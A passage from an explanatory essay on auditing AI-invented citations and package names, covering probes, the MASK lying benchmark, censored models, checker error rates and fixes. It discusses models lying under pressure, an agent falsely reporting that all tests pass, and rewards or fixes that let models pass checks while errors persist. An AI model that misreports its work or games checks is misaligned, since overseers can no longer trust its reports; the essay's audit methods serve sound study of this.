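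That experiment supports both sides. Models do detect unfamiliar names, which suggests that they sometimes invent details despite an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar. But a model can also invent details because its "known" feature is active when it should not be, and the closest human equivalent is an honest false memory.

For citations, researchers have used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Naboulsi trained one to separate true from false general statements. It had an AUC of 0.947 on those statements but 0.434, no better than chance, on citations written by the same 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from other questions, and question difficulty did not explain this result. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained separate probes for wrong authors,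 titles, years, venues and identifiers in a larger model. Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others.

The activations differ between real and invented references, but neither study found a general signal of falsehood that the model was ignoring. The difference might only reflect how familiar a name or title is. Naboulsi explicitly declines to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

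Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, could often decode the start of the correct answer from the middle layers of models that had answered a factual question wrongly. They call this "decodability" rather than belief or knowledge, partly because which facts appear available depends on the decoding method. When they boosted the correct first word so that the model produced it, most of the full answers were still wrong. A trace of the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model could have given it.

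### Separating belief from assertion

MASK tests for lying using only the model's outputs. It uses a pressure prompt to give the model a reason to state something false, such as a wrong figure for the 2020 US poverty rate in a press statement. It then uses neutral prompts to ask about the same fact three times, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. MASK counts the statement made under pressure as a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other but contradict it.

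In published results for ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). After a follow-up question that removed the pressure, GPT-4o's admissions matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases.

These rates come from prompts that people wrote to provoke lies, and the test does not measure the intent to mislead, which is part of the scenario. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, MASK records "no belief" and does not count a lie. Most invented references would probably fall into that category, because a model that names different authors each time has no stable answer to contradict.

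### Knowledge that censored models withhold

MASK creates the pressure itself, whereas *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese companies had already trained to avoid or deny politically sensitive facts. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, for instance, Qwen3 usually answers that the government has always protected them, but occasionally it describes the restrictions.

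The researchers chose 90 questions that tended to produce false answers and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times. The smaller model mentioned 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honest answers about unrelated subjects, it mentioned 73%. That training didn't cover the sensitive topics in the questions, so the model must have had the facts already.

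The researchers also showed the censored models their own answers and asked whether the answers were accurate. When the prompt attributed an answer to another model, the censored models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking for a confession worked much less well. The larger model admitted to errors in too many truthful answers, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor should therefore ask the model to assess the statement as someone else's instead of asking whether it lied.

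This is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than an invented reference, because there was a true answer to withhold and the models sometimes gave it. The stick-insect objection still applies to intent, since the developers chose the false statement and the models may only be repeating it.

### Four tests for an auditor

An auditor can start by checking whether the truth was in the model's context. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept clear evidence in the context as sufficient grounds for attributing a belief, so a transcript alone can then show the falsehood. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that MASK does the same when a prompt supplies the facts, without asking separate questions about belief. But a model may be unable to read text in its prompt correctly, and the resulting mistake is an ordinary error. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3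 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

The auditor should also ask the question neutrally, in a new conversation and several times. Hollinsworth's team accepts a neutral answer as evidence of belief if the only change is removing an incentive that would be expected to produce the falsehood. The test needs a control, such as questions about real but obscure papers. If a model denies that 90% of its invented papers exist but also denies that 60% of the real ones do, its denials are weak evidence of what it believes.

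Another sign is that the errors tend to make the model's work look better than it was. To check for this, the auditor should compare error rates rather than counts. Suppose an agent reports success after 20 of 1,000 failed test runs, and failure after 9 of 9,000 successful ones. The error rates are 2% and 0.1%, so false reports are 20 times as common where they help the agent. Random misreading would not produce such a gap, but training that rewards apparent success would, whether or not the model has anything like intent.

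Finally, the auditor can compare how sure the model sounds with how sure it is. Different answers to the same question, such as the three birthdays, suggest that the model was guessing. A bare reference has no obvious place to express doubt, so a model may sound sure only because it was asked for one. But models can leave out references when the prompt allows it. In Naboulsi's experiment, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.

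### One invented citation and one false test report

The table applies the tests to the Marwick and Oyelade reference, written by a chatbot without web search, and to an agent's claim that "all 48 tests pass" right after a run in which 3 failed.

| Test | Invented reference | False test report |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the context | No | Yes, in the tool's output |
| Correct answer to a neutral question | Possible: ask whether the paper exists, mixed in with real papers | Likely: show the output and ask how many tests failed |
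| Falsehood favours the model | Yes, but every invented reference makes an answer look better sourced | Yes, and the auditor can compare it with errors in the other direction |
| Hidden low confidence | Yes, if the named authors change from one session to the next | Unlikely, because the output is plain |

The false reference may be only a bad guess. It is reasonable to call it reckless if the model, when asked neutrally, reliably answers that the paper does not exist and that real papers of similar obscurity do, because the model then had some way to detect that the reference was doubtful but cited it without a caveat. Calling it a lie would require evidence that the model internally represented the paper as non-existent while citing it, which neither the follow-up questions nor the probes provide.

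If the model can read the output correctly when asked, the false test report is a knowing falsehood by Hollinsworth's definition. It might still be a habit, since many reports of finished coding work end with "all tests pass". To check, the auditor can rerun the task many times with the same three failures and tell the agent in half the runs that an unfinished job is acceptable. A habit should produce the false sentence about equally often in both halves. If the sentence mostly disappears when an unfinished job is acceptable, the report depends on what the agent stands to gain, which is about the closest a behavioural test can get to evidence of intent.

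## How far can a measured rate be trusted as a measure of the model?

The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers covered 97.1 million references. If its system had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabrications Topaz's team reported. A rate measured in published text therefore depends on the checker's mistakes as well as the model's. It also depends on how many fabrications people removed before publishing, and on how developers and authors respond once they know someone is checking.

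### How few false alarms an audit can afford

If the system's precision was 91%, as CIDRAP reports, it wrongly flagged one in every 270,000 references. Its specificity (the share of genuine references that a checker accepts) was therefore 99.9996%, which few checkers approach.

False alarms distort rates in the same way when epidemiologists test for a rare disease. Suppose a share $\pi$ of references is invented. A checker catches a share $\text{Se}$ of these (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and accepts a share $\text{Sp}$ of the genuine ones. The share of references that it flags is then

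$$p = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

Zhao's excess-over-baseline method is the same formula, with the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT in place of $1-\text{Sp}$.

For example, suppose a program flags 500 of 50,000 references, or 1%. In earlier tests it caught 90% of invented references and accepted 99.5% of genuine ones. The estimated true rate is

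$$\pi = \frac{0.010+0.995-1}{0.900+0.995-1} = \frac{0.005}{0.895} \approx 0.56\%$$

The program has caught about 250 of the roughly 280 invented references, but half of its flags are false alarms.

An error in the recall figure would have a limited effect here. If the program catches only 60% of invented references, the estimate rises to 0.84%. But if the specificity is 99.0% instead of 99.5%, the estimate falls to zero, and below 99.0% it becomes negative. An auditor who had tested the program on 400 genuine references and seen two false alarms could not tell these cases apart, because the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 0.06% to 1.8%.

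Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a rapid HIV test. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate near zero or several times 2.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the study that validated the test, which included only 32 people without HIV.

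The denominator of the formula measures how much a flag reveals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. The comparison of five citation checkers that Badalova and Mayr published in July 2026 contains an extreme case:

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Se + Sp − 1 |
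|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 0.48 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 0.46 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 0.46 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.26 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.02 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so on these documents its flags did not distinguish between the two, and no formula could recover the true rate of faulty references from them. HalRef is designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may explain part of its poor result.

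The correction also fails when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged conversations with transaction agents and reported no defects in a batch that contained some. If a checker catches 20% of errors and flags none of 1,000 items, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The same paper also warns against mixing units. For instance, using a checker's recall for kinds of error in place of its recall for individual replies gives at best a rough idea of the true rate.

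### Checkers that behave differently on real papers

Any correction assumes that the checker makes the same mistakes in the audit as it did in testing. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on two sets of references in *CiteAudit*. The first set contained clean database records as the genuine references and fakes that the researchers made by altering such records. The second came from real manuscripts and contained 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones.

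| Checker | Genuine flagged, clean set | Genuine flagged, real set | Faulty missed, clean set | Faulty missed, real set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 47.7% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 1.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on 3,586 clean references, so an auditor relying on that test would have trusted every flag. But on real reference lists, it wrongly flagged almost half. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out the genuine references, for which GPTZero's false-alarm rate nearly tripled between the two sets.

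CiteAudit's own system did best on the real set. If 1% of references were faulty, though, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. The benchmark also counts a real paper with the wrong authors or venue as fake, so these figures don't measure invented references alone.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 language models and a plain DOI lookup on 2,526 references, covering 14 kinds of error. On the main test set, the DOI lookup wrongly flagged 4.3% of genuine references and caught 22% of the faulty ones. The models' false-alarm rates ran from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If 2% of references were faulty, about one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best checkers would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. If the share of faulty references were 0.27%, Zhao's figure for PubMed Central, about one in 40 of Gemini's flags would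 be correct.

Letting a model search databases can make it wrongly flag more real references as faulty. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more faulty references, but its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43%. Kim and colleagues attribute such increases to models flagging a reference as soon as one lookup fails, even though every database lacks some real papers. They recommend flagging a reference only if several databases all lack it or if its details contradict a record.

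A checker's error rate can change between one audit and the next. In the same tests, rewording the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. This last error is a particular problem for measuring trends, because new papers cite recent work, and a checker that wrongly flags recent work more often would show fabrication rising even if there were none.

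*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes an audit in which errors in the checker produced the entire result. İlter first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, and took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. A second look at the 939 flagged citations found that none was fabricated. One cause was a search pattern that picked up extra text after a DOI, which made the lookup fail. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

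The new audit took the bibliographies from the papers' source files instead of the PDFs, and never treated a failed lookup as proof that a cited paper did not exist. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit missed all 13 and overstated the rate by a factor of about 120. The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, is probably too narrow, because 11 of the 13 came from two papers.

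Different checking rules can also give quite different rates for the same text. In Naboulsi's experiment on asking models for citations, the 74% figure for trained models came from a corrected procedure. Naboulsi's preregistered rules gave 57% for the same answers because they accepted every reference that the lookup had confirmed. The lookup had passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new answers, and re-examining the doubtful confirmations uncovered many more fabrications.

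### The people between the model and the page

Even a perfect checker would measure only what reached publication. If $s$ is the share of references that authors take from a model, $f$ is the share of those that the model invented, and $k$ is the share of inventions that survive checking and editing, the published rate is roughly

$$R = s \times f \times k$$

Two models can lead to the same rate of invented references in published papers even if one invents references five times as often as the other. Suppose authors take 10% of their references from a model that invents 5% of them, and overlook half of the inventions. Then 10% × 5% × 50%, or 0.25%, of their published references are invented. If they instead take 50% from a model that invents 1%, and again overlook half, the published rate is 50% × 1% × 50%, which is also 0.25%.

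For the same reason, a rising rate does not show that models are getting worse. Authors may be asking models for more references or checking fewer of them. The overall rate also rises if the least careful authors write a growing share of papers, even if every author and every model behaves as before. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv authors whose papers contained invented references had published far less than comparable authors before 2023, but that by 2025 their output had grown 1.9 times as much as that of the comparison group.

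Audits have measured some parts of the human filter. About 79% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, and about 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version. But outsiders can't see the references that authors looked up, failed to find and deleted, and these deletions may be the largest part of the filter.

A published rate sets a lower limit on the model's rate, because neither $s$ nor $k$ can exceed 1. If models produced all the invented references behind arXiv's 0.39%, the models its authors used invented at least 0.39% of the references those models supplied. If models supplied only a fifth of all references, the minimum is about 2%. These limits apply to the average across all models in use, because papers rarely record which model supplied which reference. Copying makes the limits less reliable, since an invented reference can be counted many times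 when later authors copy it from each other.

### Samples closer to the model

To measure $f$ directly, an auditor needs text that people have not yet edited. Each available source has its own gaps:

| Source | What has already filtered the output | Main bias | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts that arXiv rejected | The authors | Weak papers, which have other faults too | Needs the platform's cooperation |
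| Public chat logs, such as WildChat | Nothing after the reply | Old models, and users willing to be public | Users may have revealed personal details |
| Donated conversations | The donors' choice of what to share | Few volunteers | Chats can mention other people |
| Agents' public code changes | The agent's own tools, and often a programmer | No private company code | Low, since the code is already public |
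| A laboratory's own traffic | Nothing, within the groups it includes | Gaps such as business customers | High, and outsiders must trust the company |

The measured rate depends heavily on which papers are sampled. The rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted papers, though the same authors might have used the same chatbots for both.

A coding agent that writes an invented package name into a project will usually try to install the package, get an error and choose another name before proposing the change. A low rate of invented names in public repositories may therefore mean only that the agent had a working terminal, not that the model rarely invents names. The rate after correction is what matters to users, but the failed commands in the agent's log are more informative for someone studying the model.

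A chat log has the opposite limitation, because it shows what the model wrote but not what the user did with it. The two kinds of data are most useful together. If chat logs showed that a model invented 5% of its references, and 0.25% of published references were invented, then $s \times k$ would be 5%. That number describes people rather than the model, and changes in it would show whether authors were becoming more or less careful.

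Privacy is a smaller obstacle to existence checks than to most research on conversations. A company could run the checks on its own systems, send only titles or package names to a registry, and publish the totals. Even titles can hint at an unpublished project, so a local copy of the registry would be safer. Outsiders would still have to trust how the company chose the conversations and decided what counts as a reference.

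### Fixes that remove the error and fixes that hide it

Once a check becomes well known, developers have a reason to make their models pass it. *PackMonitor* describes the most complete fix so far, which makes it impossible for a model to write an unregistered package name in an install command. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. After `pip install`, the program blocks any token that could not lead to a name on a list of registered packages, and it allows the name to end only when it is complete. On five small open models, the share of invented packages fell from between 3% and 8% to zero. The models took 7% to 28% longer to answer and scored the same on a general coding test.

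The guarantee covers only whether the package name exists. One example in the paper is `google-protobuf`, an unregistered name that a model might suggest for the package `protobuf`. The program would let the model write "google-", because many registered names begin that way, and would then block "protobuf". The model would have to complete a different registered name, which would pass the lookup but install the wrong package. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, though they acknowledge that a valid package may not work in the user's program.

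Retrieval is a weaker fix. When the researchers put valid package names into the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell from 8.4% to 5.8%, but Qwen2.5-Coder's did not improve. For citations, a developer could go further and have the model choose a record from a database, then have software print the reference. Every reference would then exist, much as every figure in the IMF's StatGPT comes from an official database. Web search alone has not been enough. Zhao's team found that invented references were still increasing in late 2025, when many chatbots could already search.

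Training can also reduce invention, but it can make the model worse at coding. Spracklen's team trained DeepSeek-Coder on examples without invented packages, which lowered its invention rate on their prompts from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of problems it solved on the general coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, a drop that a registry lookup alone would not have detected.

The choice of reward also matters. Naboulsi built a scorer that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without looking anything up. It scored a fully trained model's answers higher than those of its untrained base version in 86% of pairs, and in 79% of pairs where the two answers differed by at most one citation. A developer who rewarded answers this way would encourage more citations, real or invented.

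Rewarding a model only for references that exist would remove its incentive to invent them, but would also encourage it to cite famous papers it knows by heart, whether or not they fit the claim. There is some evidence that chatbots already tend to do this. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, even the real references favoured more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers did.

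### Do support errors fall as well?

One kind of error could replace the other. Suppose a model writes 100 references, of which 10 are invented and 9 are real but do not support the claim. The developer then blocks invented references, and the model replaces those 10 with real papers, 6 of which are irrelevant. The number of real papers that do not support the claim rises from 9 to 15, so the total number of bad references falls only from 19 to 15, but a check that tests only whether references exist would find no errors. The remaining errors are also harder to find than invented references, because a reader who looks up the paper will see that it exists.

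The studies of these fixes have not settled whether this happens in practice, because they measured whether citations exist, not whether they support the claims. Naboulsi planned to report unsupported citations separately, but the checking procedure recorded none among tens of thousands of citations. It is far more likely that the procedure missed them than that the models produced none. In Claude Opus 5's clinical answers, the quotations were flawless but often supported only part of a claim, which shows that a model can do almost perfectly on one check and poorly on the other.

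An auditor therefore needs a second measurement to tell whether a fix has worked. Each time the existence check runs, someone could read the sources for a few hundred of the references that passed and check whether they support the claims they are cited for. That sample would be too small to detect rare errors, but support errors seem common enough that it would show a large change in their rate.

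### Bans and rejections

Sanctions for fabricated references target authors and do not change the model. arXiv has introduced one-year bans for authors who submit such references. The program chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references without sending them to review, according to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026). Journal publishers have been more cautious. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with concerning references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are concerning. PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution must judge.

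If such penalties work, authors will check their references more carefully and the published rate will fall, even if chatbots invent as many references as before. A fall after 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that models had become more truthful.

Sanctions can also make an audit undercount invented references, because they lead authors to screen their papers first. Suppose a conference's submissions contain 100 invented references, and the authors run a free checker that catches 90, which they delete. If the conference then runs the same checker, it will find none of the remaining 10. Correcting for the checker's 90% recall does not help, because zero divided by 0.9 is still zero. Recall measured on unscreened references no longer applies once authors have screened them. Paper mills adapted to published screening rules in much the same way. A conference can reduce the problem by using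 a checker that works differently from the free ones, or by having people read a random sample of reference lists.

Penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Kim and colleagues report that ICLR's checker had a significant false-positive rate and that every flag is an accusation against a named author. Most current checkers are imprecise enough that a ban based on a single unreviewed flag would usually punish an honest author.

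### Registries that fill up with inventions

An existence check works only if the registry does not list things that models made up. Google Scholar already has entries for some invented papers because other papers have cited them, so an author who looks one up may conclude that it is real. In all four collections that Zhao's team studied, references to works that existed only as such entries have become much more common since 2024. Models trained on papers that cite these works may also learn the invented titles.

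This decay makes a model look better over time. Suppose models keep inventing 0.5% of their references, while the share of invented references that already have an entry rises from 5% to 30%. A checker that trusts the entries would report that the rate of invention fell by about a quarter, from 0.475% to 0.35%, even though it had not changed.

For citations, the effect should be limited for now, because Topaz's test of 26 models found that they mostly invent new titles instead of repeating published ones. Package names are more vulnerable because models often repeat the same invented name, and anyone can register it. People had registered 25 of the names in Churilov's study. A restriction such as PackMonitor's has the same weakness, since developers must keep updating the list of permitted names, and an update adds any invented name that an attacker has registered in the meantime. The model's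 measured rate of invented packages remains zero, but a command that used to fail harmlessly now installs the attacker's code.

Checking dates offers some protection against invented papers that have gained index entries because someone cited them. A paper supposedly published in 2019 should appear in a copy of the index saved in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. The computer-science index dblp publishes monthly copies that could be used for this check, and a package's creation date could be used for code. The method cannot help with the newest works, because a real paper from last month may not be indexed yet and an invented one may already be.
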